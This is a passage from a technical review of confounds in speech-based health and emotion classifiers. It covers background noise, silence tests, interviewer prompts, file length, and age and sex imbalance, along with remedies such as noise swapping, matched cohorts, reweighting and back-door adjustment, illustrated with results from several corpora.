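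They then trained a model on participants' speech and tested it on the interviewer's. Its predictions matched the participant's diagnosis in 83.1% of cases, although the interviewer did not have the disease. Interviewers may speak differently to patients, but the silences make the room or equipment a more likely explanation. In a Mandarin dataset with the same picture task, accuracy was 81% on the original audio, 64.1% on the interviewer and 57.3% on silence. About 59% of the Mandarin recordings came from healthy people, so the accuracy on silence is no better than always answering "healthy".

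None of these recordings exists in a clean version, so nobody can measure directly how much the noise contributed. Amiri and Kodrasi (2024), in *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, therefore added noise to clean recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 without. The two groups received different but related noises, such as a kitchen for one and a living room for the other. With the speech a hundred times as powerful as the noise, a convolutional network scored 99.9% on test recordings with the same noises and 54.1% on the clean originals. With the speech ten thousand times as powerful, the scores were 84.8% and 77.2%. At the higher noise level, frozen wav2vec 2.0 scored 98.1% on the noisy recordings and 70.3% on the clean ones.

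### Five more tests, with mixed results

In September 2026, Melanie Jouaiti and Ning Ma extended the silence test to five corpora in *All I Hear is Noise*. They used two standard sets of acoustic features, with 88 and 6,373 measurements, and wav2vec 2.0 embeddings. For each, they trained gradient-boosted decision trees on about 80% of the speakers and tested them on the rest. The table gives the weighted F1 for the embeddings, which is the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size. The number of test speakers is 20% of the total.

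| Corpus | Task | Test speakers | First second | Full recording | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| E-DAIC | Depression | 55 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 26 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's | 7 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's | 22 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

E-DAIC is an enlarged version of DAIC-WOZ. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the classifiers predicted where each recording was made instead of whether the speaker stutters. They predicted the site better from silence than from full recordings, which confirms that the test can detect differences between rooms or equipment.

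Jouaiti and Ma's scores are more mixed than their conclusion that silence frequently matched or beat full recordings across all the datasets. Across the five corpora and three kinds of feature, classifiers did better on silence in seven comparisons, equally well in one and worse in seven. Three of the seven comparisons that favoured silence come from UCLASS, where the label is not an illness. In the two Parkinson's corpora, classifiers never did better on silence without denoising than on the full recordings. In one of these corpora, MDVR-KCL, they scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on this silence, compared with 0.74 to 0.87 on full recordings, so that corpus shows little sign of a shortcut in the background noise.

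The depression result is also weaker than it looks. Silence did as well as speech, but neither did much better than a constant answer. In E-DAIC, 209 of the 275 participants were not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would give a weighted F1 of about 0.66. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 on silence and from 0.66 to 0.75 on full recordings.

Among the illness datasets, TORGO has the highest silence scores but only three test speakers. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The earlier TORGO results, from tests on every speaker in turn, are better evidence. In MDVR-KCL, one misclassified speaker changes the accuracy by about 14 points, so its reassuring result is uncertain too.

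How to interpret a good score on the first-second test depends on whether that second contains speech. It had no detected speech in 85% of the TORGO recordings and 84% of the depression interviews, but in only 10% of the Neurovoz recordings, so a good score on Neurovoz may come from the voice. Jouaiti and Ma also trained on the first second and tested on full recordings, with scores between 0.65 and 0.84. The 0.73 for TORGO suggests that what the classifier learned from mostly speechless audio is present throughout the recording.

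Imperfect speech detection is a more serious weakness. The detector in this study initially counted audio as speech only when its speech score exceeded 0.8. Quiet or slurred words, which will come mostly from patients, can fall below this threshold and be labelled as silence. *Automated detection of pronunciation errors in non-native English speech employing deep learning* (2022) cites an accuracy of 85% for detecting unvoiced periods and calls silence removal very inaccurate for the least intelligible speakers in UA-Speech. Schu and colleagues used a speech recogniser to find the non-speech segments, so their results may have the same fault. For the Pitt corpus, Liu and colleagues used the timestamps in manual transcripts, which makes their result the most convincing of the group.

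The Neurovoz recordings are supposed to share one room and one set of equipment, yet classifiers given only silence scored between 0.65 and 0.71. In *Evaluating pretrained speech embedding systems for dysarthria detection across heterogenous datasets*, Wihlborg, Goodall and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 17 sets of speech features. Average accuracy was 79.62% within Neurovoz but 51.08% when classifiers trained on Neurovoz were tested on a Slovak Parkinson's corpus. Differences in recording conditions may have contributed to that drop, but the change from Spanish to Slovak could also explain much of it.

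### When silence carries the illness

The silent parts of a recording may contain real evidence about a speaker's health. *Acoustic Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Spontaneous Speech* (2026) lists more frequent pauses among the candidate signs of cognitive impairment, and a microphone may also record laboured breathing between phrases. An above-chance score on silence alone is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the recording conditions give the label away.

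Using the same amount of silence from each recording removes most of the information about timing. When Liu and colleagues used only the first 35 seconds of joined silence, accuracy on Pitt was still 98.9%. If breathing or pause length explained this result, silence should also help identify the disease in Mandarin speakers, but it held almost no information about the disease in their recordings. Audio from before the first question, or from the interviewer, is an even better test of recording conditions because the participant contributes little or nothing to it.

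Testers can also check which moments in a recording affect the classifier's score. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an emotion classifier trained on data with coughs added as a false clue. A method that rates the importance of each moment located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. If the important moments are breaths, a clinician can judge whether they sound abnormal, but if they are steady hum, the score probably doesn't reflect illness.

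A silence score near chance does not rule out recording differences between the groups either. Reverberation is audible only when there is a sound to reverberate, and a microphone alters the voice as well as the background. ADReSSo is a set of Pitt recordings that the organisers balanced by age and sex, denoised and evened out in volume. Liu and colleagues reached only 61.3% from its silences. Yet *Beyond Decodability* reports that a measure of reverberation differed between patients and controls in the training data (p < 0.001), although not in the test data (p = 0.216). Background noise did not differ in either. A silence test would probably miss the difference in reverberation.

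### File length and gain in a study of vocal fold paralysis

*Identifying bias in models that detect vocal fold paralysis from audio recordings* compared 77 patients with 77 controls matched by sex, approximate age and smoking status. The controls' reading samples had all been cut to 3.5 seconds, while the patients' averaged 10.25 seconds. A random forest given only the length of each file had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.87 for one given 88 acoustic features.

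The held-vowel recordings had similar average lengths, 4.11 seconds for controls and 3.74 for patients, but length still helped predict the label. Logistic regression on length had an AUC of 0.70, and a random forest reached 0.86. Nearly all the controls' files had the same length, while the patients' were both shorter and longer, so a model could treat any unusual length as a sign of paralysis. As with age, logistic regression alone would have understated how well length predicts the label, because it can learn only that longer files are more likely to be patients' or that shorter ones are.

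When the researchers examined which features influenced their models, they found that the patients' recordings were louder, although paralysis of a vocal fold usually weakens the voice. Software had prompted people with weak voices to speak up, and staff had probably raised the microphone gain for some patients. Clinicians also rated the patients' recordings as having more background noise. Their ratings of noise and recording loudness alone predicted the diagnosis with an AUC of up to 0.77.

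The researchers then trimmed the patients' reading samples to 3.5 seconds and removed every feature clearly related to loudness. The models did about as well as before. A dataset can therefore contain both a shortcut and real evidence, although the remaining features may still have carried some trace of the gain.

### Questions and wording that reveal the label

Interviewers respond to what people tell them, so their questions can reveal the diagnosis. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, a person in another room operates a virtual interviewer called Ellie, which has 191 prompts. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained one model on transcripts of the participants' answers and another on Ellie's prompts alone. The model trained on answers had an average F1 of 0.85 across the two classes, and the model trained on prompts had 0.88. Combining the two gave 0.90.

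The model trained on Ellie's prompts relied on a short part of the interview about past mental health problems. Participants who report a diagnosis of depression get follow-up questions, such as whether they still go to therapy. A second type of model scored 0.84 using prompts from the second half of the interview and 0.60 using those from the first. The follow-up questions are informative only because the participant has already disclosed a diagnosis, which a questionnaire could record more easily.

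These scores come from 35 interviews, and results on new data are less consistent. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of model on the 47 official test interviews. One type scored 0.62 with prompts and 0.59 with answers, far below its earlier results, and the other scored 0.53 with prompts and 0.68 with answers. On ANDROIDS, an Italian corpus with human interviewers, the second type scored 0.98 with prompts and 0.79 with answers. The team transcribed the interviewers' words automatically from the audio outside the participants' timestamps. In an example from E-DAIC, transcribed in the same way, "Thanks for watching!" appears as the interviewer's words. Speech recognisers can produce such phrases from silence or noise, so some of the apparent effect of the prompts may come from the recording conditions.

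A classifier can also memorise which sentences go with which label. In *Beyond the Labels*, Pešán, Kesiraju and colleagues (2024) examined CLSE, a dataset in which people judge sentences while memorising letters, and each recording is labelled as low, medium or high mental load. The 1,800 recordings contain only 81 different sentences. The team predicted each test recording's label from its sentence alone, choosing the label that sentence had most often in the training data. This gave an average recall of 0.57, where chance is 0.33.

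They then divided the data so that no sentence appeared in both the training and test sets. The sentence rule's score fell to 0.33, and the score of a classifier based on HuBERT, a pretrained speech model, fell from 0.74 to 0.52. The new division allowed the same speakers in both sets, but each speaker appears under every label, as in acted emotion corpora.

In IEMOCAP, the acted emotion corpus, predicting the most common emotion in each scene gave an average recall of 0.62 across four emotions. Models using the audio scored between 0.67 and 0.71. Words are legitimate evidence of emotion in ordinary conversation, but in IEMOCAP the scripts and assigned situations partly determined what speakers said. A model meant to recognise tone of voice should be tested on scenes absent from its training data.

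### What denoising and loudness normalisation fixed

Liu and colleagues removed steady background noise from the Pitt recordings and scaled each one to the same peak level. Accuracy then fell from 98.9% to 63.1% on silence and from 97.2% to 82% on the original audio. The same processing barely changed the Mandarin results, so it probably removed little evidence of the disease.

In the five-corpus study, denoising lowered the silence score in 11 of 15 comparisons, but it did not hide the recording site in the full UCLASS recordings. With wav2vec embeddings, the score from silence fell from 0.89 to 0.66, while the score from full recordings stayed at 0.85. With the 88 acoustic features, the score from full recordings rose from 0.68 to 0.84. The two sites may have recorded different kinds of speakers, but these results show that testing denoised silence can greatly understate how well the site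 can be identified from the full recording.

Loudness normalisation did even less for TORGO. Jouaiti and Ma scaled the recordings to the same average power because loudness features had influenced their classifier most. Other features then became the most important, and silence still scored 0.92. Scaling changes speech and noise by the same factor, so it cannot change the ratio between them. If $P_s$ is the power of the speech and $P_n$ that of the noise, the noise in a recording scaled to a total power of 1 has power

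$$\frac{P_n}{P_s+P_n} = \frac{1}{1+P_s/P_n}$$

At the average signal-to-noise ratios in UA-Speech, noise would make up about 30% of a control's scaled recording and 85% of a patient's.

Stronger denoising can replace one clue to the label with another. *Exploring In-Context Learning Capabilities of ChatGPT for Pathological Speech Detection* (2025) warns that the denoised version of UA-Speech still separates patients from controls, because the distortion that denoising adds depends on the original noise. Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, measured this effect by giving each of four emotions in IEMOCAP its own background noise. A classifier trained and tested on the clean originals scored 59.3%. When they cleaned the noisy training and test recordings with the same neural network, the score was 85.4% with one network and 79.4% with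 another. Cleaned speech cannot contain more emotion than the clean original, so the classifier must have used traces of the noise.

Exchanging noise between the groups works better. Amiri and Kodrasi took noise from the pauses in a patient's recording and added it to a control's, and vice versa:

$$\hat{y}_h = y_h + \sqrt{\frac{P_{s_h}}{P_{s_p}}}\;\hat{n}_p, \qquad \hat{y}_p = y_p + \sqrt{\frac{P_{s_p}}{P_{s_h}}}\;\hat{n}_h$$

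Here $y$ is a recording, $\hat{n}$ the estimated noise and $P_s$ the power of the speech, with $h$ for healthy and $p$ for patient. The square roots make each noise equally loud relative to the speech in both recordings. In the Parkinson's experiment, this raised the convolutional network's accuracy on clean speech from 54.1% to 67.4% and lowered it on noisy speech from 99.9% to 76.3%. With the exact noise instead of an estimate, accuracy was nearly equal, at 68.3% on clean speech and 70.5% on noisy speech.

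With four emotions, each recording needed noise from all three other groups. Adding noise from one group at a time left the shortcut almost intact. At the higher noise level, the classifier still scored 89.2% on noisy speech and 28.0% on clean speech. Adding noise from all three groups gave 50.1% and 37.9%. The method depends on pauses that contain only steady noise, and it does not correct differences in microphone, reverberation, file length or wording.

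## Comparing cases and controls of the same age and sex

In a matched evaluation, researchers score the speech model only on cases and controls of the same age and sex, so neither trait helps it rank a case above a control. Matching is useful because researchers cannot swap speakers' ages between two recordings the way they can swap background noise.

### How to draw matched cohorts

1. Make a table with one row per speaker, giving the label, age, sex and the speech model's score, averaged over that person's recordings. The score must come from a model that did not train on that person.
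2. Choose a tolerance, for example the same sex and an age within two years.
3. Take the cases in random order. Pair each with the control closest in age who is still free and within the tolerance, and drop everyone without a partner.
4. Compute the AUC of age itself, and of sex, on the people who remain. Both should be close to 0.5.
5. Compute the speech model's AUC on the same people.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, for example 2,000, and average the results.

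The matching needs to be repeated because the order in which cases are matched affects who stays in the sample. If two patients are 70 and 72 and the only control close to their age is 71, the patient matched first gets that control and the other may be dropped.

A narrow tolerance makes the groups more alike but leaves fewer pairs. The COVID-19 researchers used ten-year age bands, which are simpler but allow a control aged 60 to be matched with a patient aged 69. Step 4 can miss a difference in spread, because age can have an AUC of 0.5 even when ages vary much more in one group than in the other. Close pairing prevents such a difference by giving nearly every patient a control of almost the same age.

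A confidence interval should come from resampling whole matched pairs. In the lung-disease study described below, resampling patients and controls separately undid the matching, and age alone separated patients from controls with an AUC above 0.60 in 14% of the samples. Resampling pairs kept the age gap small in every sample.

### Matching the test set or the training set

Matching only the test set shows how well an existing model works when age and sex cannot help it. Lenain, Weston and colleagues (2020) did this in *Surfboard* with data from mPower, the smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. They trained one classifier on 50,515 recordings of a held vowel and scored it on three test sets, each with equal numbers of recordings from patients and controls. The AUC was 0.85 when test speakers could also appear in the training data, 0.79 with new speakers, and 0.69 with new speakers matched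 by age and sex. A smaller training set cannot explain the drops, because all three scores came from the same classifier.

A model may score low on a matched test set because the voice holds little sign of the disease, or because the model learned to rely on age instead of the signs that are there. Retraining on matched data can distinguish between these explanations, though it leaves fewer people to learn from. In the COVID-19 study and the Bridge2AI Parkinson's study, models retrained on matched or age-restricted data scored within 0.02 of the original models, so the imbalance had probably not kept the original models from learning signs of the disease.

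When the training data are matched too, both members of a pair should go into the same fold. If a 64-year-old patient is in the training data and the matched control is in the test data, a model that has learned anything about age will tend to classify that control as a patient. In their speaker-independent tests on mPower, Chaibub Neto and colleagues put one member of each pair in the training set and the other in the test set, to keep the ages in the two sets balanced. That stops age from helping the classifier, but it can also push scores below chance, and may have made the disease harder to detect in their 22 men.

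### A Swedish corpus in which the age gap changed direction

In August 2026, George Kafentzis and Nikoletta Arvaniti published *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, a re-analysis of 1,246 recordings from 68 Swedish speakers, 30 of them with COPD. The speakers had used their own phones to record themselves holding the vowel "ah" on various occasions over six months. In *COPDVD*, Idrisoglu, Dallora and colleagues (2024) had reported an AUC of 0.82 on this corpus for a classifier that used age and sex as well as voice. Age and sex were both among its important inputs.

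Whether the patients are older than the controls depends on what one averages over.

| Mean age | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Each person counted once | 72.7 | 65.1 |
| Each recording counted once | 71.0 | 73.0 |

One control, aged 80, made 306 of the controls' 810 recordings, while the median speaker made eight. Without that person, the controls' average age per recording would be about 68.8, so this one speaker is enough to reverse the difference. Older controls and younger patients also tended to record more often. The average age per person is the relevant one, because the classifier diagnoses people.

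The original article described the groups as matched within five years, with mean ages of 72.04 and 72.13. Kafentzis and Arvaniti suspect that these were averages over recordings. Later papers from the Swedish team suggest a simpler explanation, that the ages describe only the people who were matched. Idrisoglu, Dallora Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel segmentation impact on machine learning classification for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, report that matching by age and sex reduced the 68 people to 48, with 1,058 recordings. Idrisoglu and Behrens (2026), in *Use of machine learning and voice for multiclass classification of Parkinson's disease*, give the same mean ages for 24 patients and 24 controls chosen from the corpus. This explanation is probably right, in which case the age gap affects anyone who uses the full corpus but not necessarily the original result.

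Matching people did not balance the number of recordings each person contributed. Everyone except the 80-year-old made only 940 recordings in total, so the 1,058 recordings must include some from that person. This one control therefore supplies more than a quarter of the data, and a model that gives every recording equal weight will learn that voice especially well.

### What remained at equal ages

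Kafentzis and Arvaniti left this speaker out and weighted the rest so that each person counted equally in training. Among the remaining 67 people, the mean ages of patients and controls differed by 0.73 standard deviations. Groups are usually called balanced if the difference is no more than 0.1. Eight of the 37 controls had no patient within five years of their age.

They trained gradient-boosted decision trees on twelve sets of inputs, always testing on new speakers. They then drew 2,000 matched cohorts, each with about 24 pairs of cases and controls whose ages differed by at most two years. They did not need to match by sex, because the groups already had similar shares of men. On these cohorts, raw age had an AUC of 0.510 (interval 0.469 to 0.551) and sex had an AUC of 0.479.

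| Inputs | AUC, everyone | AUC, matched | 95% interval, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without age** | | | |
| 49 voice features | 0.696 | 0.717 | 0.552–0.859 |
| Voice, sex | 0.702 | 0.682 | 0.498–0.845 |
| Voice, without duration | 0.691 | 0.681 | 0.505–0.835 |
| Voice, sex, throat symptoms | 0.703 | 0.679 | 0.495–0.842 |
| 14 classical voice measures | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.488–0.823 |
| **With age** | | | |
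| Voice, sex, 52 extra spectral features | 0.741 | 0.679 | 0.524–0.818 |
| All 107 features | 0.717 | 0.632 | 0.479–0.769 |
| Voice, sex | 0.712 | 0.626 | 0.474–0.778 |
| Sex only | 0.716 | 0.595 | 0.410–0.760 |
| Voice, sex, throat symptoms | 0.677 | 0.580 | 0.431–0.736 |
| Sex, throat symptoms | 0.704 | 0.575 | 0.394–0.747 |
| Age alone | 0.709 | 0.531 | 0.423–0.649 |

On the full group, the model using age alone scored 0.709 and the best combination scored 0.741. None of sixteen comparisons between models showed a difference distinguishable from zero. On people of the same age, the models without age scored about as well as before, with an average change of −0.008, while the scores of those given age fell by 0.108 on average.

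The result for the 49 voice features, 0.717, is the highest of five, so it is probably slightly too high. Only two of the five intervals exclude chance, although two others include it by 0.005 or less. Some other results suggest a real signal. All five models without age were above chance on average precision, which gives more weight to the people ranked highest. With a second kind of boosted tree, all five were also above chance on AUC. With logistic regression, none was clearly above chance, and the scores ranged from 0.545 to 0.628.

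The features that best separated the groups were also only weakly correlated with age. Jitter and variation in pitch, each used alone, had AUCs of about 0.73, and their correlations with age were 0.16 to 0.24. These AUCs are somewhat too high because they were calculated on the same people used to find the best features.

Patients held the vowel for 15.3 seconds on average and controls for 16.7. Kafentzis and Arvaniti could not tell whether the difference came from weak breath or from the recording instructions, so they also tested a model without duration. Idrisoglu and colleagues describe the task as holding the vowel for as long as possible, so duration is legitimate evidence about the lungs.

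### Why a trained age model is a poor check

Step 4 uses raw age because a cross-validated age model can fall below chance on matched people. In an extreme case, ten people are all 70 and five of them are patients. A model using only age predicts, for each person, the share of patients among the other nine. That share is 4/9 for a patient and 5/9 for a control, so every patient scores below every control and the AUC is 0, even though age is unrelated to illness in this group.

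The effect was smaller but visible in the COPD data. A logistic regression on age, sex and throat symptoms had an AUC of 0.382 on the matched cohorts. A voice model with an AUC of 0.51 on those cohorts would seem to beat this baseline by 0.13, but it would do no better than raw age.

### What happened when the model received age

The effect of age as an input is measured most fairly by comparing models that differ only in whether they include it. The table gives AUCs on the matched cohorts, first without age and then with it.

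| Method | Voice and sex | Voice, sex and throat symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, tuned | 0.682 → 0.626 | 0.679 → 0.580 |
| Boosted trees, fixed settings | 0.710 → 0.576 | 0.693 → 0.569 |
| Logistic regression | 0.549 → 0.580 | 0.545 → 0.549 |

Kafentzis and Arvaniti argue that the tree models given age learned less from the voice. A boosted model adds small trees one at a time, each chosen to reduce the remaining errors as much as possible, so splits on age tend to come first and leave less error for the voice features to reduce. Shuffling age among speakers lowered the AUC of one such model by 0.060, while shuffling its most useful voice feature lowered it by 0.028. Removing age after training would not make the model learn more from the voice, so it has to be trained without age.

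Part of the loss may also arise because the matched AUC compares every patient with every control, including people of quite different ages. A model given age will raise the score of a 75-year-old control and lower that of a 60-year-old patient. This adds noise to the ranking even if the model has learned to recognise the illness from the voice. Setting the age input to the same value for every test speaker before scoring would show how much of the loss comes from this noise.

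Logistic regression performed no worse with age included, which suggests that including age does not harm every type of model. Logistic regression estimates the weights of age and voice features together, so including age can correct the weights of voice features that change with age. With 24 pairs, though, differences of 0.03 or less mean little. There is therefore good reason to leave age out of boosted trees, but the benefit is unproven for simpler models.

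### Sampling the mPower data in six ways

*A mobile-assisted voice condition analysis system for Parkinson's disease* lists accuracies of 86% and 96% on mPower from two studies that did not ensure patients and controls were balanced by age and sex. Brenner and colleagues tested how much such scores depend on sampling. They trained a support vector machine on four sets of acoustic features and scored it by five-fold cross-validation.

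To balance the data, they removed samples step by step until the classes and sexes were even and the age distributions matched in ten-year bands. One version kept half of the data and another kept a fifth. To check the effect of having less data, they also drew random samples of the same sizes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Data | Surfboard | ComParE | AVEC | eGeMAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
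| Everything, speakers overlap | 83.2 | 82.4 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| Everything, speakers separate | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| Random half | 70.2 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 65.1 |
| Balanced half | 61.4 | 63.1 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Random fifth | 67.8 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 63.6 |
| Balanced fifth | 56.2 | 57.1 | 56.5 | 52.6 |

Separating the speakers lowered scores by 11 to 12 points. Using a random fifth of the data lowered them by another 2 to 4, and using a balanced fifth instead lowered them by 10 to 12 more. The drop was smaller with half the data, where balancing lowered scores by 7 to 9 points compared with a random half, probably because keeping more people left more of the imbalance in place.

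The random samples make this design better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but they do not isolate the effect of age and sex. Balancing also equalised the numbers of patients and controls, so a classifier could no longer gain accuracy by favouring the larger class. This may account for some of the 10 to 12 points. All three *Surfboard* test sets had equal classes, so they avoid this problem. Matching lowered the AUC by 0.10 there, which supports the view that age and sex explain much of the drop.

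Akhaddar and colleagues found a similar decline with WavLM, a pretrained speech model. Its accuracy on mPower fell from 69.0% with 690 samples to 56.9% with 452 samples from people aged 50 to 70. Almost all of the loss was among women, whose F1 fell from 83% to 61%, while men's fell from 54% to 52%. This could be because female patients in the larger set were older than female controls, but the paper reports ages by sex, not by diagnosis. The smaller sample may also have contributed, since accuracy was 53.0% with only 100 samples.

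### What matching costs

Matching's most obvious drawback is a smaller sample. In the COPD study, it dropped 19 of 67 participants, mostly younger controls, and an AUC from the remaining 24 pairs had a standard error of about 0.076. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of pairs, so an interval of plus or minus 0.05 would take roughly 210 pairs. The Bridge2AI estimate of 0.760 for Parkinson's disease is also imprecise because it comes from only 28 pairs.

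The people who remain after matching also differ from those a clinic would see. The COPD result covers only the ages at which the corpus has both patients and controls, so it gives no information about people under 50. Half of a matched cohort is ill, so with a sensitivity and specificity of 70%, 70% of positive results would be correct. In a population where 5% have the disease, only 11% would be. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* addresses this mismatch by drawing matched samples from a cohort of 4,377 people and weighting them to represent the whole cohort. Calculating these weights requires knowing how the researchers drew the sample, which is rarely possible with volunteers.

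Matching can also remove part of the signal. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* points out that matching makes controls resemble cases in everything associated with the matched trait. If that trait is a consequence of the disease, as a sore throat can be of COVID-19, a valid marker will look weaker than it is. Matching by age carries less risk, because the disease does not change anyone's age. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* cites simulations in which matching biased estimates towards no effect. But when the trait was related to both the disease and the measurement, leaving it unmatched caused a larger error in the opposite direction.

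### Differences that matching leaves or creates

Matching by age and sex does not remove other differences between the groups. Idrisoglu and Behrens trained a classifier to distinguish Parkinson's disease, COPD and health in 96 people of similar age, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. All the Parkinson's patients came from mPower and spoke English, and all the COPD patients came from the Swedish corpus. On 24 new speakers, the classifier never labelled a Parkinson's recording as COPD, and its AUC for Parkinson's disease was 0.993. It could have separated the two diseases just by recognising the corpus. That would not have identified the healthy speakers, who came from both corpora, and consistent with this, most of the errors were between healthy people and COPD patients.

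The search for matching controls can itself introduce a confound. This probably happened when Webber and colleagues added healthy volunteers recorded under more controlled conditions. Their model then separated healthy speakers from people who had a diagnosis but had noticed no change in their speech, with an AUC of 0.97. On five outside datasets, it separated healthy speakers from patients with AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.84, even though many of those patients had audible symptoms. Differences in language and disease could explain some of this gap, but recording conditions are an obvious possible cause. The AUC of 0.93 for separating people with and without noticeable symptoms is more trustworthy because both groups had used the same online service.

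In the Swedish corpus, recording conditions are also the main alternative explanation for the 0.717. The speakers used their own phones at home, and jitter and other voice measures can change with the microphone. Idrisoglu and colleagues recruited everyone through the same research clinic, asked them to record in a quiet place and listened to each recording for unwanted sounds. These precautions make a large difference in noise between patients and controls unlikely, but the two groups may still have used different phones. The re-analysis had only tables of computed features, so it could not include a silence test. The tables also lack smoking history. Smoking is a major cause of COPD and can roughen the voice by itself, so a classifier could separate patients from controls of the same age by detecting smokers.

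## Reweighting the training data and subtracting the confound

Matching makes cases and controls alike by dropping people, which usually leaves small studies with too little data. Reweighting keeps everyone but counts some people more than others during training, so that the confound no longer predicts the label. Confound regression estimates how much the confound changes each acoustic feature and subtracts that amount before training. Both methods require a record of the confound for every training speaker.

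### Weights for the invented table

Each person's weight is

$$w = \frac{P(\text{label})\,P(\text{confound})}{P(\text{label},\text{confound})}$$

The numerator is the share of people who would have that label and that confound if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have both. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to Kamiran and Calders, who designed it to remove discrimination from training data without changing any labels.

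In the invented table of 200 people, 55% are men and half are cases. If sex and illness were unrelated, there would be 0.55 × 0.5 × 200 = 55 male cases. The table has 80, so each one gets a weight of 55/80, or 0.69.

| | People | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male cases | 80 | 55 | 0.69 |
| Female cases | 20 | 45 | 2.25 |
| Male controls | 30 | 55 | 1.83 |
| Female controls | 70 | 45 | 0.64 |

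After weighting, the rule "men are cases" is right for 55 cases and 45 controls out of 200, so its accuracy falls from 75% to 50%. Cases and controls are now equally common within each sex, so the most accurate classifier follows the weak sign of illness, which could not change any decision in the original data. That classifier is right 60% of the time, and would still be in a clinic where the disease was equally common in both sexes.

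The price is lower precision. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give a weighted average about the same precision:

$$n_\text{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{200^2}{268.8} \approx 149$$

Matching by sex would keep 30 pairs of men and 20 pairs of women, or 100 people, so reweighting uses more of this dataset. But after reweighting, the 20 female cases carry 45% of the weight among cases, and a model still has only those 20 voices to learn from about how the illness sounds in women.

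When each person has several recordings, researchers should calculate the weights by counting people and then divide each person's weight among their recordings.

### Rare and missing combinations

A strong confound makes the weights extreme. In the UK COVID-19 data, only 164 infected people were recruited through REACT-1, the random population survey. Balancing infection against recruitment channel would give each of them a weight of 50. Together they would account for 62% of the total weight among infected people, and the effective sample size would fall from 37,018 to about 2,700.

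If a combination is missing, the formula divides by zero. Suppose the invented table had no female cases. Weighting the three remaining groups would lower the balanced accuracy of the rule "men are cases" only from 85% to 69%, because every woman would still be a control. The Bridge2AI comparison for Parkinson's disease includes 62 Canadian patients and no Canadian controls, so no set of weights can balance it by country.

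Reweighting can also do harm when the disease really is more common in one group. Ionescu and colleagues simulated data, not speech, in which a group making up 20% of the population had a prevalence of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. Reweighting raised the share of cases missed in the smaller group by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the problem. The gap between the groups in the share of cases missed narrowed, but about three quarters of that narrowing came from missing more cases in the smaller group. A voice test can avoid this harm by adding each group's true prevalence back as a separate factor after training, as with age.

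### Resampling, and weights for age

If the training software does not accept weights, researchers can draw a new training set in which each person's chance of selection is proportional to their assigned weight. This repeats people from rare combinations but adds no new voices. Downsampling discards people from common combinations until the groups are even.

*Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), a comparison of fair classification methods, explains that Kamiran and Calders's approach rests on an assumption that if the label and confound are independent in the training data, the predictions should also be independent of the confound, provided they are reasonably close to the true labels. A speech classifier with an AUC of 0.7 makes too many errors for this assumption to be reliable, so its scores still need to be checked on matched speakers.

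Age has too many values for a table, but the same formula can be written as

$$w = \frac{P(\text{label})}{P(\text{label} \mid \text{age})}$$

A logistic regression that predicts the label from age can estimate the denominator (the propensity), which is the probability that a person of that age has that label. Suppose half of all participants are patients, but only 5% of the 45-year-olds are. A 45-year-old patient then gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and a 45-year-old control gets 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53.

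These weights work only if both groups include people of every age and the regression correctly describes the relation between age and diagnosis. As with the confound-only baseline, a logistic regression on age alone can miss a difference between the groups in how widely ages vary. After weighting, the age bands should therefore contain similar shares of patients and controls. Capping very large weights limits the influence of individual speakers but leaves some imbalance.

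### Averaging over the confound

Back-door adjustment changes how a model makes predictions instead of how much each person counts. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, adapted it from causal inference for cases in which the confound $z$ is known during training but not when the classifier is in use:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\,p(z)$$

1. Train the classifier with both the features $x$ and the confound $z$ as inputs.
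2. For a new person, calculate the probability of illness once for each possible value of the confound.
3. Average these probabilities according to how common each value was in the training data.

In the invented table, a man with the weak sign of illness has an 80% probability of being a case, compared with 30% for a woman with the sign. Since 55% of the people are men, the average is 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.30, or 57.5%, and everyone with the sign now gets this prediction, regardless of sex. Without the sign, the probabilities are 64% for men and 16% for women, which average to 42.4%.

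The example is simpler than real speech because its only feature contains no information about sex. A recording does contain such information, so a model can learn part of the effect of sex from the audio, and the averaging removes only the part assigned to the separate sex input. To shift more of the effect to the separate input, Landeiro and Culotta code the confound as 10 instead of 1. Their logistic regression penalizes large coefficients, and the larger value lets a small coefficient have a large effect. The model then relies less on words that merely correlate with the confound.

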